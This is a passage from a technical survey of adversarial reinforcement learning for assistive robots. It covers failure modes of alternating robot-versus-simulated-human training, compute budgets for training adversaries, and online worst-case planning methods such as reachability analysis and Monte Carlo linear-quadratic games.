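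In larger games, PATROL's policies did better than those from ordinary self-play. PATROL's runner in You-Shall-Not-Pass won 42% of games against the self-play blocker, while the self-play runner won 18%. PATROL won about three-quarters of its games against self-play in StarCraft II. Training took about 1.8 times as long. Using two pairs of policies instead of one raised the runner's win rate from 33% to 42%, and a third pair added only two percentage points.

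### When the best response has no limit

Alternation can also jump away from an equilibrium that does exist. In another invented example, x is how far a person has leaned from a safe position. At each step, the robot pulls them back by kx and the person leans further by ℓx, so x becomes (1 − k + ℓ)x. The robot pays x² plus the square of its own effort, and the person pays 2.56 times the square of theirs. Starting from x = 1, the robot's total cost minus the person's is

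$$C(k, \ell) = \frac{1 + k^2 - 2.56\,\ell^2}{1 - (1 - k + \ell)^2},$$

as long as 1 − k + ℓ lies between −1 and 1. The robot wants C to be small and the person wants it to be large. The equilibrium is at k ≈ 0.88 and ℓ ≈ 0.34, where C is about 1.88.

Suppose the robot starts at k = 1. The penalty on leaning then outweighs the person's gain from it, so the person's best response is to do nothing. Against someone who does nothing, the robot saves effort by lowering k to about 0.62. The person can then raise C as high as they like by moving ℓ towards 0.62, where the lean stops shrinking. After two exact updates, the controller is no longer safe and the person has no best response.

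This is a *linear-quadratic* problem, the simplest standard setting in control engineering, with linear motion and squared costs. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020) found in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* that the usual alternation can easily destabilize such systems. They also proved that a more careful scheme converges. It requires the robot to start with a controller that is already stable against the adversary, and the adversary to be solved again between the robot's updates. In the example, any k between about 0.80 and 1.08 is safe. Small robot steps from k = 1, each followed by a full adversary response, converge to k = 0.88.

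### What contact does to the theory

Most of these assumptions fail when a robot arm touches a person. Contact forces change abruptly, so the motion isn't linear and the value function may not be smooth. For example, a millimetre's difference in the position of the person's elbow can determine whether it touches the gripper, and that contact can change the rest of the session. The finite-game proofs don't apply directly, because joint angles and forces vary continuously. The careful linear-quadratic scheme has to start from a controller in the safe set, and nobody has a formula for that set in this setting.

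The convergence results for games in which both players see the full state don't cover the itch and dressing tasks either, because in those tasks the robot has to infer things about the person.

ADV-0 also depends on a shortcut that works better for cars than for robots in contact with patients. It estimates the damage from a candidate movement by overlaying that movement on paths the car drove recently, without running the simulator again. This is reasonable when the two vehicles don't touch until the crash. But when a person leans on a robot arm, the arm's path changes immediately, so a stored path is little use for predicting what would happen next.

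### Adversaries that are too weak or too strong

An alternation can settle down because the adversary has missed an effective attack. If the adversary in the brace-and-push game never learns to push right, the robot braces left forever and scores 0.9. Both curves are then flat, even though the robot has the worst possible policy.

PATROL's robustness tests show how hard this is to rule out. Guo and colleagues froze each trained policy and trained new attackers against it. In every game, the new attackers won less often on average than the opponent from the original training, and the researchers take this as support for their guarantee. But attackers that do worse than that opponent haven't finished learning, as with the Battleship hider, so their win rates can't establish the policy's worst-case performance. The comparison with self-play is still informative, because the same attack generally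 did better against self-play policies.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues repeatedly trained a superhuman program for the board game Go against adversaries that had learned to beat it. The program became resistant to the attacks it had practised against, but newly trained adversaries still found ways to win. Most of the successful attacks were variations on one trick, which involves a group of stones that forms a closed ring. The program had learned to handle particular versions of the trick, but the underlying weakness remained. Go has exact rules, no hidden information and no physics, so there is little reason to expect that training a robot against a simulated patient will be easier.

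An adversary can also be so strong that the robot learns nothing. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, found that a simulated walker trained against forces spent much of its time collapsed or nearly motionless. Their method, RACER, changes the adversary's reward to

$$r_A = -\big(r_R + \mathcal{R}(s)\big),$$

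where r_R is the robot's reward and 𝓡(s) measures how close the robot is to failure. For the walker, 𝓡 grows when the torso drops below a set height, tilts too far or moves too fast. The adversary loses points while the robot is in trouble, so it learns to ease off and let the robot recover. On the walker, easing off in risky states gave clearly higher returns than ignoring risk, and attacking harder in those states badly destabilized training.

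The choice of 𝓡 needs care for an assistive robot. If 𝓡 included high contact force, the simulated person would learn to stop struggling whenever the robot pressed too hard, which is when a real patient might pull away. The altered reward also makes the game no longer zero-sum, so the damage the adversary causes is no longer an estimate of the worst case. A designer could use RACER early in training, then return to the plain objective for the later rounds and for every test.

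### Outdated value estimates

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms use a *critic*, a network that estimates how much reward will follow from an action. When training alternates, much of the past experience the critic learns from is out of date.

Suppose a human pushes left, and the critic learns that bracing left succeeds 90% of the time and bracing right 40%. The human then starts pushing right. If each attempt moves the critic's estimate a tenth of the way towards the new success rate, the robot braces left another 12 times before the estimate for bracing left falls below 40%. It then switches only because bracing left looks worse. The critic's estimate for bracing right is still 40%, although the true success rate is now 80%. A human who changed tactics every ten attempts would always switch again before the robot did.

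Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UACER*, reduce the noise in these estimates by training five critics at once. The critics start from different parameters and use different activation functions, so that they don't all make the same mistakes. Their estimates combine as

$$Q = \mu + \beta\,\sigma,$$

where μ is the average of the five and σ is their standard deviation. β falls from 1 to about 0.19 over training. Early on, the robot favours actions that the critics disagree about, which makes it explore. Later it relies mostly on the average. Results improved with up to about five critics and then levelled off or got worse.

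UACER includes a proof that the combined estimate approaches the true value. The proof assumes that the critics are unbiased and independent, but all five learn from the same target and so share its errors. It also treats their average as exact, although even the average of five independent critics would have a typical error about 45% as large as a single critic's.

RACER has a related remedy for algorithms with two critics. These algorithms normally use the lower of the two estimates, to avoid overconfidence. If one critic predicts 10 and the other 6, the algorithm uses 6, and the more the critics disagree, the more pessimistic it becomes. RACER adds a penalty on the disagreement,

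$$L_{\text{cons}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(q_0 - q_1)^2}{4(S + \delta)}\right],$$

where S is the average size of the estimates and δ is a small constant. The paper describes the penalty as roughly independent of the reward scale. However, multiplying all rewards by ten makes the penalty ten times larger and the main training loss a hundred times larger, so a new task may need a new weight.

Both papers froze each trained robot and trained a new adversary against it. Two tasks appear in both papers, with identical figures for the older methods. UACER and RACER build on QARL, an earlier method that starts with an adversary that often acts suboptimally and gradually makes it more rational.

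| Method | Walker, return against a new adversary | Cheetah, return against a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Plain alternation | 258 ± 50 | 268 ± 52 |
| QARL | 254 ± 47 | 293 ± 42 |
| RACER | 300 ± 47 | 310 ± 27 |
| UACER | 342 ± 8 | 313 ± 30 |

UACER's gain on the walker is large and consistent. The cheetah results overlap, and so do those for RACER and QARL on the walker. Each figure comes from five random seeds. One paper calls the spread a standard error and the other a standard deviation, although the numbers match. UACER did best on harder tasks, such as a one-legged hopper, where it scored 97 against 15 for the next-best method.

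The evidence for RACER's critic penalty is weaker. On the walker, the average return was 214 without the penalty, 264 with a weight of 0.0001 and 205 with a weight of 0.001. On each of the four tasks, a weight of 0.001 did worse than no penalty, while a weight of 0.01 did better. This pattern has no obvious explanation, and with five seeds some of it is probably noise.

It is also unclear how much of the instability comes from the changing adversary. The UACER paper reports the average percentage drop in performance from one evaluation to the next. On the hopper, this was 28% for UACER, 36% for QARL and 33% for a robot trained with no adversary. In a cart-and-pole task with rare rewards, it was 17% for UACER, 36% for QARL and 61% with no adversary. The five critics may mostly be helping with ordinary training noise. This is useful, but it wouldn't stop a cycle, because the brace-and-push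 robot would go round the same four pairs of actions even with perfectly accurate critics.

### Symptoms and checks

A designer who has saved the policies from every round can test for each of these problems separately.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's reward rises in its own phases and falls back in the adversary's, with no long-term trend | Cycling | Play the newest robot against adversaries from several earlier rounds. In a cycle, it loses again to one that an earlier robot had learned to handle. |
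| Both sides' rewards go flat | An equilibrium, a local equilibrium or a weak adversary | Train new adversaries for longer and from very different starting behaviours. None should do less damage than a stored adversary or the cooperative human. |
| The robot's reward drops close to zero and stays there | An overpowering adversary or self-sabotage | Freeze the adversary and train a new robot against it alone. If that robot also fails, tighten the adversary's limits. |
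| Forces or joint speeds grow from round to round | A robot policy outside the stable region | Make the adversary's effort about 10% cheaper and retrain it. A sudden jump in damage means that the robot is close to the edge. |
| The robot keeps repeating an action that has stopped working | Outdated value estimates | Run new sessions with the current adversary and compare the critic's predictions with the rewards that follow. |
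| Different random seeds end with very different policies | Several local solutions | Play each seed's robot against the adversaries from all the other seeds, and compare the worst results. |

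## What it costs to compute the adversary

Most of these checks call for more adversaries, and each adversary needs its own reinforcement-learning run. Attacking an image classifier is much quicker, because software can trace the classifier's error back through the network and find a harmful change to the picture in a few steps. An attack on an assistive robot is a whole policy, which must specify a movement for every situation that can come up in a session. Physics simulators rarely give a reliable gradient through contact, so the simulated human has to learn by trial and error over thousands of sessions. Retraining the robot changes its weaknesses, so the search has to start again. Rational policy gradient makes each run slower still because it requires extra differentiation. Planning a harmful movement directly, or solving for it on a grid, avoids the training run but has other drawbacks.

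### Why contact is slow to simulate

A policy picks an action several times a second, but the physics engine has to advance in much smaller steps because contact forces rise steeply once two surfaces touch. With a coarse step, a simulated arm can sink into the robot before the engine applies a contact force, and then shoot out again. *Scaling Whole-Body Human Musculoskeletal Behavior Emulation for Specificity and Diversity* (2026) simulates a human body driven by muscles in steps of 0.002 seconds, with ten steps per action.

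In each of those small steps, the engine has to find forces that satisfy all the joints and contacts together. This is harder for a human body than for a typical robot, because some human joints move together, as in the shoulder, and the body can touch its surroundings in many places at once. Loops of joints also add computation. *Isaac Lab* (2025), which describes NVIDIA's simulator for robot learning, notes that a walking robot with such loops needs more solver iterations to stay stable. A chair-mounted robot that grips the sitter's forearm forms a similar loop.

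Soft materials take more computation to simulate than rigid ones. *Isaac Lab* stores a rigid object as one position and orientation, but a soft object as a mesh of points that can each move. *Right-Side-Out* (2025), which trains two robot arms to turn clothes the right way out, needed time steps of 0.0007 seconds to simulate the cloth. Its robot acts 20 times a second, so the simulator runs about 71 steps for each action.

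### The bill for one frontier

He and colleagues published what RIGID cost on the itch task. Each adversary trained for 120 iterations, and an iteration consisted of 4,800 environment steps followed by an update. An environment step here is one action by each side. A session of 100 steps stands for 15 seconds, so

$$120 \times 4{,}800 = 576{,}000 \text{ steps}, \qquad 576{,}000 \times 0.15 \text{ s} = 86{,}400 \text{ s} = 24 \text{ hours}.$$

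Each adversary therefore interacted with the simulated robot for a full day of simulated time, in 5,760 short sessions. (At the ten actions a second usual in *Assistive Gym*, it would be 16 hours.) No volunteer would do that for every new version of a robot. Training each adversary took 12 core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core running for one hour). That is about 13 steps a second on each core, including the time for learning, or twice as fast as real time.

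A frontier takes 54 such runs, or 648 core-hours and 54 days of simulated interaction. The 18 runs in each pass can go in parallel. He and colleagues say the three passes can too, but the later passes choose their values of λ from earlier results, so in practice they have to wait for those results. With 18 cores, one per run, a frontier would take about 36 hours.

The adversary's computing time doesn't include training the policies that must exist before the search can start. The cooperative human and its first robot trained together for 400 iterations of 19,200 steps, or 7.7 million in total. The robot under test then trained for 240 iterations of 9,600 steps, or 2.3 million. If those steps ran at the same speed as the adversary's, training the pair took about 160 core-hours and training the robot under test took about 48. Both figures are estimates because the runs used different software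 and update settings.

These computing requirements are also for a simplified task. He et al. cut the session to 100 steps to speed up training and allowed only two itch positions. Their robot learned largely by copying the robot from the original cooperative pair, and a robot facing a new adversary may have no expert to copy.

### A budget for the whole alternation

Let N be the number of rounds, k the number of adversaries in each round, c_A the cost of one adversary and c_R the cost of one robot run. The alternation then costs

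$$C = N\,(k\,c_A + c_R).$$

The estimates below use RIGID's settings, with 12 core-hours for an adversary and 48 for a robot.

| Plan | Calculation | Core-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ten rounds, three adversaries in each | 10 × (3 × 12 + 48) | 840 |
| Ten rounds, three adversaries in each, one frontier at the end | 840 + 648 | 1,488 |
| Ten rounds, three adversaries that train as long as the robot | 10 × (3 × 48 + 48) | 1,920 |
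| Ten rounds, a full frontier in each | 10 × (54 × 12 + 48) | 6,960 |

Pretraining adds about 208 core-hours to each plan. The third plan is included because RIGID's adversaries trained for only a quarter as many steps as the robot they attacked. Training both equally, as Czempin and Gleave did with their populations, reduces the risk of a weak adversary. He et al. acknowledge that their RIGID runs only approximate the true frontier and that more runs would reduce the error.

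The second plan seems to be the best use of computing for evaluating robots, because the full range of naturalness matters more for the tenth robot, which someone might use, than for the nine before it.

Several things can push the total up. If S is the number of times the designer repeats the whole procedure with new random seeds, L the length of a session relative to RIGID's 15 seconds, and f the share of runs that fail and need repeating, then roughly

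$$C_{\text{total}} = \frac{S\,L}{1-f}\; C.$$

Five seeds, 30-second sessions and a 20% failure rate multiply the computing time by 12.5, from 840 core-hours to 10,500. A ten-minute wash is 40 times as long as RIGID's session and would take 33,600 core-hours even with one seed and no failures. That assumes learning from a long wash takes no more sessions than learning from a short scratch. It probably takes more, because it is harder to work out which of several thousand movements caused a loss.

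The formula also uses the same computing time for every adversary, but later ones may need more. *Minimax Exploiter* (Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues, 2024) reports that as the main player in a competitive game improves, counter-strategies become harder to find and waiting for them becomes a bottleneck. If each round's adversaries take 20% more computing time than the previous round's, the 840 core-hours rise to about 1,410.

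Scoring stored policies against each other takes little compute by comparison. Ten rounds with three adversaries produce 11 robot policies and 31 simulated humans, counting the original pair. Playing 100 sessions for each of the 341 pairings takes 3.4 million steps, or about 71 core-hours, so there is little reason to economize on scoring.

Elapsed time doesn't rise in proportion to total computation, because runs within a phase can go in parallel but each phase has to wait for the one before. With one core per run, the first plan takes 12 hours for the adversaries and 48 for the robot in every round, or 25 days in total. Computing a full frontier in each round takes eight times as much computation but only 40% more time, or 35 days, provided that 18 cores are free. If processors are plentiful and time is short, it makes sense to speed up the robot's run first.

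Game-playing systems show how much computing adversarial training can require. According to Bairamian and colleagues, a training system called TLeague, which keeps a large pool of players and specialist attackers, ran for 57 days on about 13,000 processors and 144 GPUs, graphics chips that each do thousands of simple calculations at once. An itch-scratching robot needs far less computing, but its training has to simulate pressing on skin, while StarCraft-style games have exact rules and no such contact to simulate.

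### What faster simulators change

RIGID's figures come from ordinary processors, but simulation has since moved to GPUs, which run thousands of copies of a scene in parallel. *Isaac Lab* reports training speeds on eight GPUs for two tasks with rigid objects, where speed grew almost in proportion to the number of GPUs. *Towards Embodied AI with MuscleMimic* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the speed for a complete human body with 416 muscles. It also cites an earlier system that simulated 290 muscles on ordinary processors and needed about ten days of training.

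| What the simulator runs | Hardware | Steps per second in training |
|---|---|---|
| Seated person and robot arm (RIGID, 2023) | One processor core | About 13 |
| Robot arm opening a drawer (2025) | Eight GPUs | Over 1,600,000 |
| Robot hand lifting an object (2025) | Eight GPUs | Over 900,000 |
| Human body with 416 muscles (2026) | One GPU | About 13,000 |

One GPU simulates the muscle-driven body roughly 9 to 15 times more slowly than the rigid tasks. That is still a thousand times faster than one of RIGID's cores, or about 16 times faster than a 64-core machine.

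Running 128 parallel copies of the scene, with 50 steps from each, gives a batch of 6,400 steps, close to RIGID's 4,800. The simulation then runs at 1,263 steps a second, so training an adversary for RIGID's 576,000 steps takes about eight minutes. Ten rounds with three adversaries take about nine GPU-hours, still far less than 840 core-hours. At the top speed of 13,000 steps a second, the 576,000 steps would take only 44 seconds, but that speed requires 8,192 copies. The policy would then get one update for every 409,600 steps, so the adversary's training would end after a single update.

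A muscle-driven adversary would need many more steps than RIGID's, though. Li and colleagues started from a policy that could already imitate hundreds of human movements, and teaching it a gentle new one such as waving took up to 100 million further steps, or about two hours at full speed. If an adversary needed as much, the 30 adversaries in a ten-round plan would take about 64 GPU-hours. Li and colleagues also found that muscle policies became unstable when the algorithm learned from each batch several times, whereas RIGID's robot went over each batch 30 times. The two kinds of body therefore don't learn the same amount per step, and comparing speed alone makes the muscle model look more efficient than it is. The muscle model may not be needed anyway, because joint motors with adjustable strength are enough for many assistive tasks. Muscles matter mainly when the designer wants to study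 spasms or fatigue.

These simulators have also become easier to set up. *mjlab* (Zakka, Liao and colleagues, 2026) installs with a single command and runs thousands of scenes on one GPU. Its ready-made tasks cover walking, imitating movements and handling objects, so someone would still have to build the simulated patient.

Simulating dressing still takes a lot of computing. The garment simulator in *Right-Side-Out* ran 64 scenes in parallel on one GPU and produced 20,000 attempts in about 25 GPU-hours, or 4.5 seconds per attempt. At that rate, RIGID's 5,760 sessions would take about 7 GPU-hours for each adversary, and a robot run of 23,040 sessions would take about 29 GPU-hours. Ten rounds, each with three adversaries and one robot run, would take about 500 GPU-hours. This estimate is very rough because the *Right-Side-Out* attempts followed a fixed script, included no learning, and had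 no person inside the clothes.

More computing time doesn't always make simulated clothing more accurate. *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (2025) points out that PyBullet, the engine behind *Assistive Gym*, still can't accurately simulate cloth on a moving arm. The study's robot was trained in a different simulator, and PyBullet was used to imitate the change in conditions when a robot moves to the real world. Minimax training might save money by also using two simulators, searching for attacks in a fast one and replaying the worst in a slow, accurate one. The replay would catch attacks that exploit errors in the fast simulator, but it wouldn't reveal failures that the fast simulator can't produce.

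### A robot trained without an adversary

GenPHRI gives a more recent figure for training the robot alone. Wang and colleagues trained their washing policy in 19.8 hours and their scratching policy in 19.0 hours, each on four GPUs, or nearly 80 GPU-hours per policy. The policies learned by imitating 1,000 simulated demonstrations, with no adversary and no moving humans. The times exclude building the scenes, collecting the demonstrations, preparing the data and earlier training attempts. Generating 50 scenarios took another 254 GPU-hours of simulation, or about five GPU-hours per scenario.

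Repeating this training for ten rounds would take almost 800 GPU-hours, not counting the time to train the adversaries. The network that picks the robot's next target from a 3D scan of the person took 17.5 of the 19.8 hours of training for washing, and the network that carries out the movement took the other 2.3. Retraining only the movement network would cut ten rounds to about 92 GPU-hours, but it couldn't correct the robot's errors in locating a moving arm.

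*Isaac Lab* describes a common way to reduce the computation that vision requires. A "teacher" policy learns from exact positions, which take little compute to simulate, and a "student" policy then learns to copy it from camera images. The alternation could use only teachers, with one student trained at the end. However, the student has less information than the teacher, particularly when the robot's arm blocks the camera, so it may have weaknesses that no adversary has been trained to exploit. New adversaries therefore need to be trained against the student.

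Wang and colleagues also wanted to simulate people with soft bodies, but this exceeded their computing budget. In a rigid model, a slight overlap between the tool and a forearm can produce a sharp force that real skin would absorb. An adversary may learn to cause that force, and the robot would then train on a problem that doesn't occur with real patients.

### Warm starts and fewer adversaries

He et al. suggest fine-tuning one base adversary instead of training all 54 from scratch, though they haven't tried it. If this halved the computing time for each adversary, the plan with a full frontier in every round would drop from 6,960 core-hours to 3,720. The plan with three adversaries would drop only from 840 to 660, because the robot accounts for more than half of that total.

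The risk is the same as when an adversary carries over from one round to the next. The frontier could consist only of gentler and harsher versions of one attack and miss every other weakness. Training one of the three adversaries from scratch in each round and warm-starting the other two would take 720 core-hours and keep at least one search independent.

Using fewer adversaries reduces computing time in proportion to the number removed, but the chance of missing the robot's worst weakness grows quickly. If one run has a 30% chance of finding it, a single adversary misses it 70% of the time, three miss it 34% of the time, and nine miss it 4% of the time. Using nine per round would raise the computing time from 840 to 1,560 core-hours. These probabilities assume that the runs are independent. Runs that share a starting point or a reward tend to miss the same things, so the real chance of missing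 the weakness is higher.

Using fewer adversaries in early rounds and more in later ones may help, because early robots have obvious weaknesses that almost any adversary will find. Using one adversary in each of the first five rounds and five in each of the last five takes 840 core-hours, the same as using three in every round, but puts most of the computing into the later rounds, when weaknesses are harder to find.

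### Letting the adversary read the robot's expectations

The adversary normally learns from the reward alone, but a designer who trained the robot also has its critic, the network that estimates future reward. Bairamian and colleagues use the critic to speed up the attacker. In the notation for a robot and a human, the attacker's reward at each step becomes

$$r_H = -r_R - \alpha\,\gamma\,(1-d)\,\max_{a} Q_R(s', a).$$

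Here r_R is the robot's reward for the step, s′ is the state that follows, and Q_R(s′, a) is the critic's estimate of the robot's future reward from that state with action a. The discount γ makes later rewards count slightly less, d is 1 at the end of a session and 0 before it, and α sets the weight of the critic. The human no longer has to wait until the end of a session to learn that a movement lowered the robot's expected reward. Bairamian and colleagues also shift the extra term so that it is never positive, because otherwise the attacker might prolong a game to collect it.

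One weakness of the method, which the paper discusses, is that the critic learned its estimates against earlier opponents, so they are wrong for a new one. In Connect 4, an attacker that relied entirely on its opponent's flawed evaluation lost most of its games. An attacker that gave the evaluation a small weight learned faster than an ordinary one.

The largest test used For Honor, a commercial fighting game. An attacker counted as finished once it won 85% of its duels against a frozen copy of the main player, and the next attacker then started from random parameters. In just over 100 hours, the method produced 16 finished attackers, compared with 13 for ordinary training. In a separate 24-hour comparison between the best seed from each method, the main player that trained against these attackers beat the one from ordinary training in 80% of 1,000 duels.

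None of these experiments involved a robot, and there are reasons to expect smaller gains in assistance. If the method again cut the computing time for each adversary to 13/16, the total for ten rounds would fall only from 840 to about 770 core-hours. Also, the ordinary attackers in For Honor learned only whether they had won or lost, whereas the reward in the itch task already changes at every step with the distance between the robot and the person. In a boxing game where attackers could earn a point for every punch, this simple reward worked better than the critic.

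The critic could also steer the search away from the failures that matter most. If the brace-and-push robot has only ever faced left pushes, its critic has not learned that a right push could cause trouble. The extra term then doesn't reward the simulated human for pushing right, so the human has to discover that push through the ordinary reward alone. The critic helps most in finding weaknesses the robot has already encountered, so one or two adversaries in each round should train without it, as should every adversary in the final test.

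### Searching for many failures at once

RIGID trains one policy for each point it tries to place on the frontier. *Quality-diversity search* looks for many different attacks in one run. In Mouret and Clune's 2015 version, the designer divides behaviour into a grid, for example by how fast the person's arm moves and how far it travels. Each cell keeps only the most harmful simulated human found so far with that behaviour. The search picks a stored human, changes it slightly, and plays it against the frozen robot. If the new version does more damage than the human stored in the cell for its behaviour, it replaces that human.

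He and colleagues mention this as a possible way to speed up RIGID but didn't test it. It looks feasible on paper, since a frontier's 31 million steps would be enough for about 31,000 candidates with ten sessions each, or roughly 310 candidates per cell of a ten-by-ten grid. The result would also show the designer which kinds of movement cause trouble, whereas several of RIGID's 54 policies may be nearly the same.

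Random changes to a neural network are an inefficient way to improve it, however, and 310 attempts may not produce a strong attack in any one cell. Ten sessions also give a noisy score, so a mediocre simulated human that happened to do a lot of damage could keep a cell that a better one should take. The search should therefore retest the occupants from time to time. The grid only separates behaviours that the designer thought to measure. If timing isn't one of them, a person who pulls away early and one who pulls away late may compete for the same cell, and the search will discard one.

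It might be better to use the search to find a varied set of starting points, then train a few of them properly. Training ten adversaries at 12 core-hours each would add 120 core-hours to the search, and they wouldn't all inherit their behavior from the same ancestor.

Whichever way of saving computation a designer chooses, it's worth testing once against adversaries trained for longer. The designer can freeze one robot, train a few adversaries using the saving, and train three more from scratch with four times RIGID's number of steps, which would take about 144 core-hours. If the longer-trained adversaries do clearly more damage, the others are too weak to train against. If both groups do about the same damage, the saving is probably safe for that robot, though both may have missed the same attack.

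## Computing the worst-case human while the robot runs

A robot can also search for the worst-case human during the session. At each control step, it takes the current positions of the person and its own arm, searches for the most harmful things the person could do in the next few seconds, and plans a response. It carries out the first action of the plan, then searches again from the new positions. The designer doesn't have to train a policy beforehand, and the search only has to cover the robot's current situation. But each search has to finish before the next action is due.

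### The exact solution

*Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs reachability* is the standard exact method for games like this. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, describe how it finds every state from which one player can force a failure, however well the other responds. A state here means all the numbers needed to predict what happens next, such as positions and speeds. The designer supplies a function g(x) that measures how far state x is from failure and is negative once failure has occurred. The value V(x) is the smallest clearance that the robot can still guarantee from x onwards. Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022), in *ISAACS*, write it for discrete steps as

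$$V(x) = \max_u \min_w \min\{\, g(x),\; V(f(x, u, w)) \,\},$$

where u is the robot's action, w is the human's (in their case a disturbance), and f gives the next state. The human chooses second in each step, so the human can react to the robot's current action but not to its later ones.

Suppose a robot hand moves towards a person's face at 4 centimetres per step, with ten steps a second. At each step, the robot can reduce this speed by 2 centimetres per step, and the person can lean forward by up to 1 centimetre. In the worst case, the gap shrinks by 5 centimetres, then by 3, then by 1, and after that the hand retreats faster than the person leans. The hand therefore needs a gap of at least 9 centimetres at this speed, and V is the gap minus 9. At half the speed, it needs 4 centimetres. A robot that assumed the person would keep still would accept a gap of 6 centimetres at 4 centimetres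 per step and hit anyone who leaned in.

A computer usually solves the equation by storing V on a grid of states. It starts with V = g and applies the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. This is normally done before the robot runs, and the running robot looks up the value for its current state.

The difficulty is the size of the grid. Hsu and colleagues solved a game for a small car with five state variables (two for position, plus speed, heading and steering angle). Their grid held about 91 million values, equivalent to about 39 points along each dimension, and took up 0.7 gigabytes. The table shows how the grid grows as dimensions are added at the same resolution.

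| State dimensions | Grid values (39 per dimension) | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90 million | 0.7 GB |
| 6 | 3.5 billion | 28 GB |
| 7 | 137 billion | 1.1 TB |
| 10 | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 65,000 TB |
| 26 | 2 × 10⁴¹ | 2 × 10³⁰ TB |

A model of a seven-joint robot arm and a person who moves ten arm joints has 34 dimensions, an angle and a speed for each joint. With a coarse grid of only three points per dimension, even 26 dimensions would take about 20 terabytes, and the grid would be barely fine enough to distinguish a bent elbow from a straight one.

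Some systems split into smaller parts that a computer can solve separately. Bansal and colleagues report exact solutions of this kind for a ten-dimensional model of a hovering drone. A person holding a robot's arm links the joints of both bodies, so it is hard to see where a designer would split the system.

### Linear-quadratic games

A much faster option is to replace the game with a simpler one. As Ogunmolu and colleagues did for their wheeled robot, the planner treats the motion near a chosen path as linear and the cost as quadratic:

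$$x_{t+1} \approx A x_t + B u_t + D w_t, \qquad \text{cost} \approx x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R_u u_t - w_t^\top R_w w_t.$$

The robot minimizes this cost and the human maximizes it. The last term penalizes the human for large movements. The solution is a pair of simple rules, u = −Kx and w = −Lx, and standard software finds the matrices K and L quickly. The earlier lean-and-pull example, which showed how alternation can become unstable, was a game of this type.

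A quadratic cost describes a collision badly. Christie and Losey (2025), in *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games*, use a simulated driving task in which getting close to the other agent costs

$$\eta\, e^{-d^2/\eta},$$

where d is the distance between the two and η sets the size of the danger zone. With η = 1, the cost at a distance of 3 is about 0.0001. If the planner builds its approximation around a path on which the person stays that far away, the simulated human gains almost nothing by coming closer, so the plan makes little allowance for it. Near the person, the cost curves the wrong way. Passing on the left and passing on the right are both cheap and going straight ahead is expensive, but a quadratic cost of the kind the method needs has only one lowest point.

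The approximate game can also lack a solution when the human's effort is penalized too lightly. Christie and Losey note that this can happen even when the original game has a solution, and that the usual remedy is to adjust R_u and R_w manually.

### Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games

Christie and Losey's method, MCLQ, uses the quick approximation as a first guess and improves it by random search on the original, unsimplified game. The robot looks for the plan that attains

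$$\overline{V}(x) = \inf_{u^{0:T}} \; \sup_{w^{0:T}} \; J_{\text{cost}}(x, u^{0:T}, w^{0:T}),$$

where u^{0:T} and w^{0:T} are the two sides' full lists of actions over T steps. The paper calls this the *upper value*. Because it measures cost rather than reward, the upper value is what the robot can guarantee when it commits first. In the brace-and-push game, with cost equal to the failure rate, the upper value is 0.6, which is the 0.4 success rate of always bracing right. Papers that maximize a reward or a clearance, including *ISAACS*, call the corresponding quantity the lower value.

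MCLQ works as follows:

1. At the start of the interaction, it solves a linear-quadratic approximation around a random path. The solution gives one list of actions for the robot and one for the human.
2. The inner search holds the robot's list fixed and makes a random change to the human's. It keeps the change if the robot's cost rises. If the cost falls by ΔJ, it still keeps the change with probability exp(−βΔJ). It does this N times.
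3. The outer search holds the human's list fixed and makes one random change to the robot's. It keeps the change if the cost falls, and occasionally if it rises, by the same rule.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat M times.
5. The robot acts, and the search resumes at the next time step without solving the approximation again.

Occasionally keeping a bad change helps the search escape a plan that is only locally best. With β = 10, the inner search keeps about 37% of changes that lower the cost by 0.1 and fewer than 1% of those that lower it by 0.5.

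As printed, the algorithm tests each change to the robot's plan against the worst-case human it found for the old plan. In the brace-and-push game it would therefore cycle, as alternating training does, and the final plan would depend on when the search stopped. The effect is probably milder for small changes to a smooth path. Rerunning the inner search before accepting each change would avoid the problem with about the same number of simulations.

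Christie and Losey also argue that the search approaches the best plan as the number of iterations grows. In one example, they put the chance of ending within one unit of it at about 99%. That figure relies on the cost function being convex in the robot's actions and concave in the human's, and they say this generally isn't true of their more realistic tasks.

### The safety margin

A human who knows the robot's whole plan and can move in any way will make almost any approach look dangerous. MCLQ therefore lets the designer keep the simulated human close to a predicted motion ŵ:

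$$\|\hat{w}^{0:T} - w^{0:T}\|^2 \le \lambda.$$

The *safety margin* λ serves much the same purpose as the limit on unnatural movement in RIGID. At λ = 0, the robot plans as if its prediction were exact. As λ grows, the robot plans for larger departures from that prediction. Unlike a limit built into training, λ can change between patients or during a session without retraining.

The margin applies to the plan as a whole, so it allows a slow drift to move the person farther than a flinch. In a 30-step plan where the human's actions are changes of position and λ = 1, the person can depart from the prediction by 1 unit in a single step, or by 0.18 units in every step. The drift adds up to about 5.5 units by the end, while the flinch moves the person by only 1. A designer worried about flinching would do better to add a separate cap for each step.

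In a simulation with one to ten people walking to their own goals, a larger λ led to fewer collisions and longer routes. Christie and Losey also tested wrong predictions. Their simulated people ignored, avoided or followed the robot, and the robot expected one of these three behaviours. Collisions were generally rarest when the expectation was right. A robot that expected to be followed stayed further from people and made less progress towards its goal. The method doesn't check whether the person is behaving as predicted, so the designer or another program has to detect when λ is too small.

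### Three simulated tasks and a drone

Christie and Losey compared MCLQ with two linear-quadratic methods and, where they could compute it, the exact solution. They averaged the results over 100 simulations of each task.

| Task | Motion and cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two points moving in a plane | Linear, quadratic | All methods had similar costs |
| Driving | Nonlinear, not quadratic | MCLQ came closer to the exact solution than the linear-quadratic methods, and the exact solution took over an hour |
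| Two seven-joint arms picking and placing objects | Nonlinear, not quadratic, 26 dimensions | MCLQ had lower costs than the linear-quadratic methods, with no exact solution computed |

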